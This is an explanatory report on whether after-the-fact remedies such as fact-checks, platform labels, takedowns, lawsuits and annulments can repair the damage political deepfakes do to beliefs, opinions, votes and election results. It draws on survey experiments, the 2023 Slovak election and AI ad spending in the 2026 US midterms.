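# Can after-the-fact remedies undo the electoral effects of synthetic media?

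## What there is to undo, and which remedies come afterwards

Synthetic media are video, audio and images generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Film studios, advertisers and election campaigns all use them. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. When a deepfake of a candidate circulates before a vote, fact-checkers can publish a correction, the platform can label or remove it, the candidate can go to court and, in very rare cases, a court can cancel the election. These are after-the-fact remedies because they begin once the fake is in circulation. How much they can repair depends on what the fake has changed, which may be much more than people's beliefs about one video.

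### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and satire

People who work with the terms "synthetic media" and "deepfake" disagree about what they cover. For *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024), the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, asked companies, academics and officials how they used the words. The forum counted AI-generated text as synthetic media, but some of those consulted doubted that it belonged there, because people experience words and pictures so differently. They also disagreed about deepfakes. Some thought the term implied an intent to mislead, which would make a "good" deepfake impossible. Some thought a deepfake had to depict a real person, while others would have included an invented scene from a war zone.

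The European Union's AI Act defines deepfakes as AI-made content that resembles existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic, a definition that Zolynski (2026) calls very comprehensive in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*. A fabricated clip of burning ballot boxes is therefore a deepfake under the Act, though no candidate appears in it. In the narrower sense, which suits a question about damage to candidates, the clip is synthetic media but not a deepfake.

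Plenty of deceptive footage involves no AI. Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* coined the term "cheap fakes" for manipulation with ordinary software or none, such as slowing a video down, speeding it up, passing off footage of one event as another, or hiring a lookalike. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* describes a well-known case, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Software that searches for traces of AI will find none in a slowed video, and a law about AI content does not cover it, but a fact-checker can deal with both kinds of footage in much the same way.

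Openly satirical AI material poses a different problem, because there may be no false belief to correct. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) counts this material as deepfakes too, and sorts deepfakes by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. Of 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election, 78.3% were openly unrealistic, such as a candidate drawn as a superhero or a film villain. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative, the kind most people worry about. These percentages are shares of items in a database and don't measure how many people saw each one. The unrealistic items may still do harm, because a mocking image can attach an unpleasant association to a candidate without deceiving anybody. The line between satire and deception is also disputed. The 2026 US midterm campaign has produced both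 lifelike attack ads and cartoonish ones, such as a mayoral candidate's ads that Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) called "more like memes than deepfakes", and campaigns have defended AI videos of their opponents as parody.

### Four things a fake can change

A fake can change a voter's factual belief about whether the candidate said the words. It can change the voter's opinion, meaning how much they like or trust the candidate. It can also change whether they vote or whom they vote for. If it changes enough votes, it can change the election result.

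The effects often come in that order, but a fake can skip a step. Before the 2024 New Hampshire presidential primary, voters received an automated phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice, which, according to The American Prospect, told them to wait until November to vote. The call targeted turnout directly, and nothing in it would make anyone think worse of Biden. The people most likely to obey it were presumably those who liked him.

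An invented case shows why repairing one kind of damage can leave the others in place. Helen Marsh is running for mayor, and the vote is on Tuesday. On Friday a fake recording circulates in which she promises a donor that she will close the city hospital. Peter, who had been leaning towards her, hears it, looks up the hospital, finds that Marsh once voted to trim its budget, and goes to bed annoyed. On Saturday the local paper shows that the recording is fake. Peter fully accepts this, so his factual belief is right again, but he is still annoyed and stays at home on Tuesday. Marsh loses by 400 votes. A month later Peter has forgotten the affair and likes her as much as he ever did.

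Psychologists call part of what happened to Peter the continued influence effect, in which information tends to keep shaping people's judgements after they learn that it is false. When readers fully accept the correction but the information still leaves them with a worse opinion of someone, researchers also call this a belief echo.

Whether the recording changed the result depends on how many voters it moved and whether they moved between Marsh and her rival or between voting for her and staying at home. Suppose 10,000 voters heard it, 4% of them moved against her, and 1% moved towards her out of sympathy. The net shift, the share moving against the target minus the share moving the other way, is 3%, or 300 votes. If all of this movement was between voting for Marsh and staying at home, she would still have lost without the fake, by 100 votes instead of 400. If it was all between Marsh and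 her rival, each switch took a vote from one and gave it to the other, and without the fake she would have won by 200.

Peter's opinion recovered in a month, but his vote stayed the same. Once the polls close (or earlier, for anyone who votes by post), no correction can change a vote, and because the ballot is secret, officials cannot ask the people who heard the recording to choose again. This finality is deliberate. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, holds that voters "must trust that their vote is final", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025).

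Opinions can still recover after an election. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe a deepfake of a politician but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week anyway. This is fairly good news for a politician's standing, but the recovery comes too late to help a candidate if the deepfake appears the weekend before the vote.

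### Who acts, and on what

The remedies differ in who has to act, and in which of the four kinds of damage they can reach.

| Remedy | Who acts | On whom or what | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fact-checkers, journalists, the candidate | People who saw the fake | Belief; perhaps opinion; the vote, if it arrives before they cast it |
| Label added to the item | The platform | The item, and so its later viewers | Belief, and perhaps opinion, among those who see the label |
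| Takedown | The platform | The item | Nothing for those who have seen it; it prevents further exposure |
| Lawsuit or penalty | The candidate, a prosecutor, an election authority | The maker or publisher | None of the four directly; it may force a removal or deter the next fake |
| Annulment | The highest electoral body or a court | The election | The result, by way of a new vote |

A correction is meant to tell people who saw a false claim that it is false, but the audience of a fact-check may not overlap much with the audience of the fake. Meta and X still label some AI-generated content, but according to The Express Tribune (2026) both have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

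A label is a notice attached to an item saying that it is AI-generated or false. Labels count as after-the-fact remedies only when someone adds them to an item already in circulation. Many laws instead require the maker to include a disclosure from the start. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that about 31 US states regulate political deepfakes and that at least 28 of them require disclosure. A disclosure can satisfy the wording of such a rule and still go unnoticed. The American Prospect describes a party committee's video with "AI Generated" in tiny capitals in the bottom right-hand corner.

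Each platform decides for itself whether to take content down. Three platforms removed the slowed Pelosi video but Facebook left it up, so anyone who wanted it could still find it.

Lawsuits and penalties target people. In Texas, it is a misdemeanour to publish a political deepfake in the 30 days before an election (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*), so the ban does not cover the earlier months of a campaign. Many disputes never reach a judge. Walker describes a candidate whose lawyers sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over his AI videos of her. He replied publicly with another AI video, of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

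Annulment is the only remedy that acts on the election result. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* allows it only in very exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, and where irregularities may have affected the outcome. The Commission wrote this after Romania's constitutional court had invalidated an election, though the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) makes clear that the Commission did not examine the facts of that case. To apply the condition about the outcome, a court has to judge whether the shift in votes could have exceeded the margin, as in the calculation with Marsh's 400 votes, but nobody observes that shift directly.

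Two further measures, prebunking and provenance, come before a fake affects voters. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Provenance means verifiable information on where a file came from and how it was altered. *Synthetic media and its identification and detection*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a technical standard with which creators and publishers can certify their media, but notes that people who make malicious fakes are unlikely to mark them. The more realistic use is for campaigns to certify their genuine footage. That could limit the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. Provenance information has to be added to a file early, but fact-checkers may use it later to make a correction faster or more convincing.

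### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from survey experiments, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes as experiments inside a questionnaire. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, show each group something different, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference between their answers is the effect of what they saw, plus some random noise.

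The second experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) divided 275 Americans among seven groups, three of which matter here. One group received no warning and watched a deepfake in which an invented local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Another watched it after reading that this specific video was a deepfake. The control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The unwarned group averaged 2.14, the warned group 0.62 and the control group −0.29.

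With only the first two numbers, the warning looks like a triumph. It cut the rating by about 1.5 points and brought it near the middle of the scale. But the middle of the scale is not where people start. To find out how much damage there was to undo, one needs people who never received the false confession, and they rated the official at −0.29. The fake on its own therefore added 2.43 points, and the share that the warning undid is

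(fake alone − fake with remedy) ÷ (fake alone − no fake) = (2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 63%.

More than a third of the effect remained. Clark and Lewandowsky say that earlier studies of warnings about deepfakes had no control group of people who hadn't seen the deepfake, and compared only people who had a warning with people who did not. Without that baseline, a study can show that a remedy helps but not that it has undone the damage.

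Cohen's d measures the size of an effect in a way that does not depend on the scale used. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Between the warned group and the control group, d was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.05. The groups had only 34 and 48 members, and the data fit anything from a slight leftover effect to a very large one. The 63% figure is equally rough.

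All of these answers came within minutes of the video. To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers question the same people again in a follow-up wave, without repeating the video. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, did this with 18 experiments and found that, on average, roughly half of the immediate effect remained after about ten days. The effect may shrink because people forget what they read, encounter opposing arguments, or at first gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Effects of new information lasted longer than effects of emphasis alone. The experiments mostly concerned policy questions such as the death penalty and the minimum wage, so they are only a loose guide to how long the effect of a candidate video lasts.

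If people who saw a fake and then a correction are back to normal after a week, the correction may have worked, or the fake's effect may have faded on its own. To tell which, a study also needs to follow a group that saw the fake but no correction for just as long, and compare both groups with the one that never saw the fake.

Even a well-designed survey experiment has limits as evidence about elections. If a clip is already famous, some of the control group will have seen it, so they are not a true untreated baseline. EGAP calls this problem pretreatment. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided it by filming their own videos of invented people, but this meant that no respondent had ever supported or opposed the person shown. Effects measured in a survey also may not carry over to real life. EGAP cites a study in Brazil in which information about corruption had very different effects on support for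 sitting politicians in a survey experiment and in a field experiment in the same setting.

Surveys also can't show how people actually vote. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, found that deepfakes of fabricated scandals planted false memories and in some cases lowered reported voting intention by up to 20%. Reported intention is about as close to a vote as a survey can get, but people often give it within minutes of watching, with no rival campaign, no party loyalty at stake and no need to go to a polling station.

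## Three positions on whether the damage can be repaired

Researchers disagree about remedies for deepfakes partly because they disagree about the damage. Some think that a fake can seriously hurt a candidate and that a good correction undoes most of the harm. Others think that part of the harm survives the correction, and that voters may cast their ballots before anyone can repair the rest. Sceptics doubt that there is much to undo and worry about the remedies' effects on political speech. Most researchers have defended only one or two premises of a position, and some of their findings support a rival one.

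### Corrections can repair most of the harm

The case for correction depends on people generally accepting the truth once they learn it. Researchers used to worry that corrections would backfire by making partisans cling harder to the false claim. If this were common, the newspaper that exposed the fake recording of Helen Marsh might have reduced her vote. *Factual corrections*, a review by Porter and Wood (2024), concludes that backfire is extremely rare and may be a product of how some studies were designed. Corrections make beliefs more accurate in many countries and across political and demographic groups.

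The improvement also has to last until people vote, which is fairly easy when the fake appears late in the campaign. Porter and Wood describe the effects on belief as neither permanent nor entirely fleeting. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2022), Coppock, Gross, Porter, Wood and colleagues saw the same pattern in the last two months of the 2020 US election, when the gains faded with time but did not vanish. Porter says something similar about other countries in George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs*, where he describes reductions in false belief that "persist for some time".

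A candidate also needs voters' opinions to recover, so the next premise is that opinion follows belief. If Peter dislikes Marsh because he thinks she promised to close the hospital, showing him that she didn't should remove his reason for disliking her. The most direct support comes from an experiment in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), where a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced, and even eliminated, the harm that fake scandal videos did to an innocent politician, as measured by viewers' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions.

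Porter and Wood, by contrast, say that corrections have little or no influence on attitudes and behaviour, with some exceptions. This need not contradict Dan, because a fact-check cannot restore an opinion that the false claim never lowered. Coppock and colleagues call the effects on attitudes "minuscule", whereas Dan's videos, which suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, did lower people's opinions of the target. Still, the claim that corrections protect the target rests on much less research than the claim that they fix beliefs.

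The case for corrections is weakest on delivery. Porter and Wood concede that, on the limited evidence available, people who see misinformation are very unlikely to see the relevant correction. A defender can answer that platforms could fix this, since they know which accounts watched the video. Porter and Wood tested corrections in a simulated Facebook feed and concluded, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation*, that companies "need not resign themselves" to misinformation. But their simulation left out the influence of friends who share a post. Companies would also have to be willing to deliver corrections, which is doubtful given Meta's and X's retreat from professional fact-checking.

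### Some of the harm survives, and the vote may come first

A fact-check persuades people that footage is false, but many viewers of a deepfake may never have thought it was true. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) distinguishes judging a video credible from coming away with a false belief, which earlier studies tended to merge. It gives several reasons why a video that viewers don't find credible could still leave them with a false belief. Memory draws on many sources, including pictures, and even a poorly doctored image can create a false memory. People also form opinions from television drama, which they know is invented. In the paper's experiment, Austrian viewers gave low credibility ratings to a deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, but it still left them with a false belief about her and a worse opinion of her.

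Implausible fakes may even do more harm than plausible ones. In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025) point to research in which deepfakes that departed sharply from political reality lowered viewers' opinions of the politician the most, even though viewers did not believe them. A fact-check confirms what such viewers already suspect, which may explain why it did little for the politician in the experiment by Hameleers's team that Petrova reports.

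Clark and Lewandowsky support only one premise of this argument. Their warning left part of the deepfake's influence in place, so they call transparency insufficient and suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting such videos. They did not test whether that influence lasts or changes votes. They also acknowledge that using a fake video of a fictional person in a fictional story may have confused participants about what they were judging. Their warning came before the video, so the result casts doubt on earlier warnings as a solution and fits better with keeping people from seeing the video at all.

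The rest of the case is about timing. Before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. According to *Deepfakes Vs Democracy*, from the British think tank BISI, it came out during the 48-hour moratorium on campaigning and press coverage, which made it very hard to debunk. The moratorium, meant to give voters some quiet before the election, also limited replies to the recording. *Democracy Distorted*, a 2026 book chapter, argues more generally that cheap generative AI lets people produce and amplify deepfakes faster than others can verify them.

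A correction can also come too early. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes two large experiments by Hyunjin Song and colleagues in which the gains from successful fact-checks were often temporary. If the fake keeps circulating, a rebuttal from early October may wear off before people vote in November, so someone has to repeat it.

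On this view, efforts should focus on the time before exposure, or on the first hours, when a takedown can still spare most of the audience. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) support acting before exposure. Their paper is for the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium whose review of randomised trials found one intervention that worked consistently: giving people short explanations, and reminders to think about accuracy, before they see misleading content. But they are concerned with AI-written text. They think people have become harder to fool with AI images, so they support acting early without sharing the fear that deepfakes have lasting effects.

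### There is little to undo, and the remedies have costs

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that voters come to an election with party loyalties, social identities and interests that a single message rarely shifts. They made a similar case in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Campaigns spend enormous sums on advertising but persuade few people. A fake has to reach voters, hold their attention and persuade them, and generative AI mainly makes it cheaper to produce, without giving the person posting it a trusted name. *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that a poor video from an old smartphone will have far more impact when the BBC shares it than a high-quality video from an ordinary social media user.

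On this view, AI also doesn't make falsehoods more believable. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfakes were about as credible as false claims in text or audio. Dan's results partly agree, since videos made with simple editing did as much damage as deepfakes. But fake text did no such damage in that experiment, so a video may hurt a candidate more than text does even if it is no more believable.

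Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argue that misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message, because people look for information that fits their views and are less suspicious of it. More misinformation therefore competes for the same small audience. The two computer scientists reviewed every case in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden call, for example, played a fixed recording that an impersonator could have made, and the US communications regulator fined the person behind it $6 million under rules that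 apply to robocalls with or without AI.

This is a good argument against blaming AI, but a weaker one against the need for repair. If an impersonator's recording of Marsh would have lost her as many votes as a cloned voice, she needs a remedy either way. The review also covers only known cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. Simon and Altay partly address this by arguing that mass persuasion would have left clearer traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. They accept that subtler effects remain possible, and a net shift of 300 votes in a mayoral race would leave no such trace.

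The remaining premise is that remedies themselves do harm. Simon and Altay warn that sweeping rules against AI misinformation could chill legitimate debate and dissent. Satire would clearly suffer, because Wack and colleagues found that most political deepfakes in their database were not meant to mislead. The objection has already had legal force in the United States, where a federal court struck down California's 2024 ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, according to the R Street Institute's *AI and Elections*. Disclosure laws have mostly gone unchallenged.

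The free-speech objection is strong against bans and compulsory takedowns but hardly applies to fact-checks, which only add speech. Talk of fakes, however, can make people doubt genuine content. Von Sikorski and Hameleers cite studies in which labelling content as disinformation, or as a deepfake, lowered trust in news generally or made accurate information seem less credible. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook genuine footage for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A guilty politician may find it easier to fool people who expect fakes everywhere.

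### Who has changed their mind

The 2024 elections moved many observers towards the sceptics on the size of the problem. Simon and Altay quote an expert working group whose participants all admitted they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role that year. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also describes deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections as limited compared with what researchers had expected. Kapoor and Narayanan's introduction originally stated that most AI use was not deceptive, but they corrected this when the count came to exactly half. They don't expect better tools to alter their conclusion, since better tools don't increase demand.

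Others are less reassured by 2024. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen but warn that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. A version of the paper by Barari and colleagues was circulating in 2021, so its deepfakes predate today's generators, and the reviews of 2024 predate the lifelike attack ads of the 2026 midterms. Simon and Altay themselves grant that overreacting to AI may do less harm than underreacting.

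None of the main authors appears to have switched sides. Von Sikorski and Hameleers wrote in 2025 that it was too early to judge whether the concern was warranted or exaggerated. An experiment that Hameleers's team published in 2026 partly supports both camps, since the damage persisted after the fact-checks but mostly faded within a week.

### Four questions that divide them

All three arguments involve the finding that fact-checks change beliefs much more than they change attitudes. Porter and Wood report it as a limit on what corrections do. People who doubt that repair is possible can read it as a sign that the damage remains. Simon and Altay cite it as evidence that persuasion is hard for both fact-checkers and fakers. Which reading is right, and what to do about it, depends on four questions.

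1. How many votes does a fake move? If the net shift is close to zero, a failed correction costs the candidate almost nothing and a ban restricts speech for little gain. A shift of one percentage point would matter in a close race and be very hard to detect.
2. When a correction or a label reaches someone who has seen the fake, does their opinion of the candidate recover along with their belief? Dan's experiment and the one by Hameleers's team point in different directions.
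3. Can a correction, a takedown or a court order take effect before people vote? A remedy that works perfectly on Wednesday is no use to a candidate who lost on Tuesday, unless a court is willing to order a new election.
4. Do prebunking and provenance do better than remedies that come afterwards? They avoid the race against the clock, but they have to reach people who don't yet know that they need them, and they may teach those people to doubt genuine footage as well.

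## How large the effect on votes is

Nobody knows how many votes a deepfake has changed in any real election. Researchers have had to rely on survey experiments, and few of these include questions about voting. Combining their results with estimates of how many voters a fake reaches gives a rough idea of which elections an uncorrected fake could change.

### What exposure does in experiments

In autumn 2020 Barari and colleagues showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed with real news about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one candidate, Senator Elizabeth Warren, in the form of a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news,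 research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad.

These results concern belief and opinion, not votes. Political scientists have tested many ads, though, so the attack ad offers a way to guess at the effect on votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, showed 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential race to 34,000 people, and on average an ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point. If a deepfake hurts a candidate about as much as an attack ad, its effect on votes should be similarly small. But most Americans already had firm views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and voters may be easier to sway when they hardly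 know the candidate.

A worse opinion of a politician also loses her few votes if the people who turn against her would never have voted for her. The Austrian experiment by Weikmann and colleagues gives a hint of this. They showed each of 802 people one of four versions of a post about Ursula von der Leyen: a real interview clip, the same clip under a false caption, a crudely edited clip, or a deepfake in which an imitator's voice says that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. On seven-point scales, viewers rated the deepfake's credibility at 2.37, against 3.78 for the real clip. They rated von der Leyen's integrity at 3.54 after the deepfake and 4.06 after the real clip, a fairly small difference (d = 0.30). The false caption and the crude edit did not lower her rating significantly. In an unplanned analysis, the deepfake did more damage among viewers with stronger anti-immigration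 views, some of whom presumably did not support her to begin with. The researchers did not ask about votes, and Austrians do not directly elect the president of the Commission.

The damage can also be concentrated in the group a fake is made for. In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) found that people targeted by a tailored deepfake thought significantly worse of both the politician and his party than the control group did. The targeted group was much smaller than the researchers had expected.

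*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports two Irish experiments that measured voting intentions, using deepfakes a first-year student made with tools he found online. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, participants rated statements such as "I would vote for [politician] if I could". A fake story about Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, lowered willingness to vote for him by 23% as a video made with a paid service and by 31% as audio. A fake story about the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Hedrih's figures conflict with the original paper's abstract, which gives the largest fall as 20%. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

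The other experiment, also from University College Cork, was much larger and found a smaller effect for video. More than 2,000 people watched a deepfake or read a story in which a politician said something damaging about housing. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, intention to vote for the politician fell by 4% after the deepfake and by 13% after the text.

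If people rated their willingness to vote for Harris on a scale, a 4% fall probably means that the average rating dropped by a twenty-fifth, not that four voters in a hundred defected. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" still votes for Harris, and someone who already disagreed was not going to vote for her anyway. The net shift in votes could therefore be well below 4 percentage points.

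In Dan's experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos damaged a fictitious politician but fake text did not. The Irish politicians, by contrast, were household names. Viewers who know nothing else about a politician may rely more on what they see and hear. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, video is most dangerous to little-known candidates.

*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 study by Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University, came closest to recording a change of vote. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, showed each of them a real or an AI-generated video for or against it, and asked again. Both kinds of video changed people's answers by similar amounts, and the researchers conclude that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media.

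Their design cannot show how much influence that is. They measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. If ten people move one step towards yes and ten others move one step towards no, the average change is one step, but the net shift is zero. They also had no group that answered twice without watching anything. Some people give a slightly different answer the second time for no particular reason, so the results would look much the same if neither kind of video had persuaded anybody. The videos also contained arguments about a policy, so the results are weak evidence of what a fake scandal does to a candidate.

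### How many votes that could mean

None of these experiments gives a usable net shift, but it is possible to work out how large one would have to be. The number of votes a fake moves is

votes moved = voters × share exposed × net shift still present on polling day

In an election with 1,000,000 voters, if 20% see the fake and the net shift among them is 0.5 percentage points, the fake moves 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 1,000 votes. As in Marsh's case, the targeted candidate's margin worsens by 1,000 votes if those people stay at home and by 2,000, or 0.2% of the votes cast, if they all choose the rival. The half-point shift is an assumption, about what one would expect from the experiments on ads.

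Only the effect still present on polling day counts, and the damage fades, often within a week. If a fake moves 1% of its viewers at first and half of them return to their original choice before they vote, the net shift among viewers is 0.5 points.

The share of voters exposed is easy to overestimate. A platform's view count includes repeat views, people who cannot vote in the race, people who scrolled past after a second, and many people who already disliked the target.

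Turning the formula round gives the net shift that a fake needs in order to reverse a result. If every voter it moves goes to the rival, this is the margin of victory divided by twice the share exposed:

| Margin of victory | 5% of voters exposed | 20% exposed | 50% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 point | 10 points | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 5 points | 50 points | 12.5 points | 5 points |

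If the voters stay at home instead, every figure in the table doubles.

Some important elections have been close enough for a small effect to change the result. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If a fake had reached a fifth of those voters and a net 0.5% of them had switched from Biden to Donald Trump, the lead would have shrunk by 10,000 votes. At 0.6%, the result would have been reversed. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost 6 million, so a fake with a 0.5% effect could have reversed that result by reaching 1% of voters. But a fake with an effect of this size cannot reverse a five-point result, even if every voter sees it.

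Small electorates are probably more vulnerable to synthetic media. A fake clip about a mayor can reach half the town in a weekend, voters may know little else about the candidates, and there may be no local newspaper to check the story.

### Slovakia, 2023

People most often cite the Slovak parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 as one that a deepfake may have decided. Two days before the vote, when the quiet period already limited replies, a fake recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*, seemed to discuss a plan that included buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. In another fake clip, Šimečka seemed to plan to raise the price of beer.

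Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won with about 23% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18%. The last polls had shown a close race, and two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia first. Some commentators abroad concluded that this might be the first election swung by a deepfake.

The exit polls are not evidence that the recording changed votes. Exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so their polls would include any votes the recording changed. A gap between exit poll and count means that the pollsters questioned an unrepresentative group or that some people did not answer truthfully. The earlier polls are slightly better evidence, since pollsters finished most of them before the recording appeared. But a drop between those polls and the result could also come from polling error,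 or from Smer being better at getting its supporters to vote.

The formula makes a decisive effect look unlikely. Slovaks cast almost 3 million votes, and Smer finished about 148,000 ahead. To put Smer in first place, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Nobody knows how many voters heard it, but if a fifth did, one in eight of them would have had to switch. A liberal voter disgusted with Šimečka also seems more likely to have chosen another liberal party, or not voted, than to have chosen Fico.

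The party that comes first doesn't necessarily govern, though, because Slovakia elects its parliament by proportional representation. Fico governed with two smaller parties, and the three together won about 43.3% of the vote. The four opposition parties in parliament won about 40.0%. To cancel that lead, about 49,000 voters would have had to switch sides, which is about 8% of the listeners if a fifth of all voters heard the recording. That is a smaller shift than changing who came first would have required, but still more than ten times the effect of a typical ad. A voter who left Progressive Slovakia for another of these opposition parties would not have changed the balance.

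*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) also argues against explaining the election result by the recording alone. It points to what had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, and to the politicians and messaging apps that helped spread it. The recording may well have cost Progressive Slovakia some votes, but it probably did not decide who governed.

A candidate's win also doesn't show that a fake had no effect on votes. On the eve of Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a doctored video appeared to show Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, according to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the video could have reduced her share by several points without changing the outcome.

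### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

Paid ads put synthetic media in front of voters for months during the 2026 midterms, and researchers could count them. The main count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. In May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million or more. By early September, its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending. By mid-October the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a total more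 than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That multiple is so large mainly because 2024 spending was no more than about $62,000.

Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the ads. In September they accounted for 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending, while the Democratic side accounted for 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending. Deck puts the Republican share of ads at 90% after the election. In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no AI disclaimer.

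These counts include many ads that use AI but are not deepfakes. The Wesleyan researchers count any ad with AI-enhanced pictures, even if it doesn't show an opponent saying something they never said. But they find ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, so they miss those in which nobody noticed the AI, and they call their total an undercount. AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI share was under 3% if the two totals cover roughly the same kinds of advertising.

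Spending on the ads does not measure how many votes they moved. In late October, Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) described the electoral impact as "yet to be seen", and the November figure still measures only spending. Estimating the effect also requires choosing what to compare an AI ad with. Without AI, a campaign would probably have spent the same money on a conventional attack ad, and Barari and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between a deepfake and an attack ad. AI may therefore have added few votes beyond those a conventional ad would have won. Unlike the Slovak recording, an ad usually names its sponsor and runs for weeks, which gives the opponent time to answer.

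### Why nobody has isolated the effect on a result

Because ballots are secret, researchers can only ask people who saw a fake how they voted, and those people differ from people who did not see it. They may use social media more, follow politics more closely or have friends who dislike the candidate, and any of these could explain a difference in their votes. Other events in the last days of a campaign can also affect votes, and researchers cannot rerun the election without the fake to compare the results.

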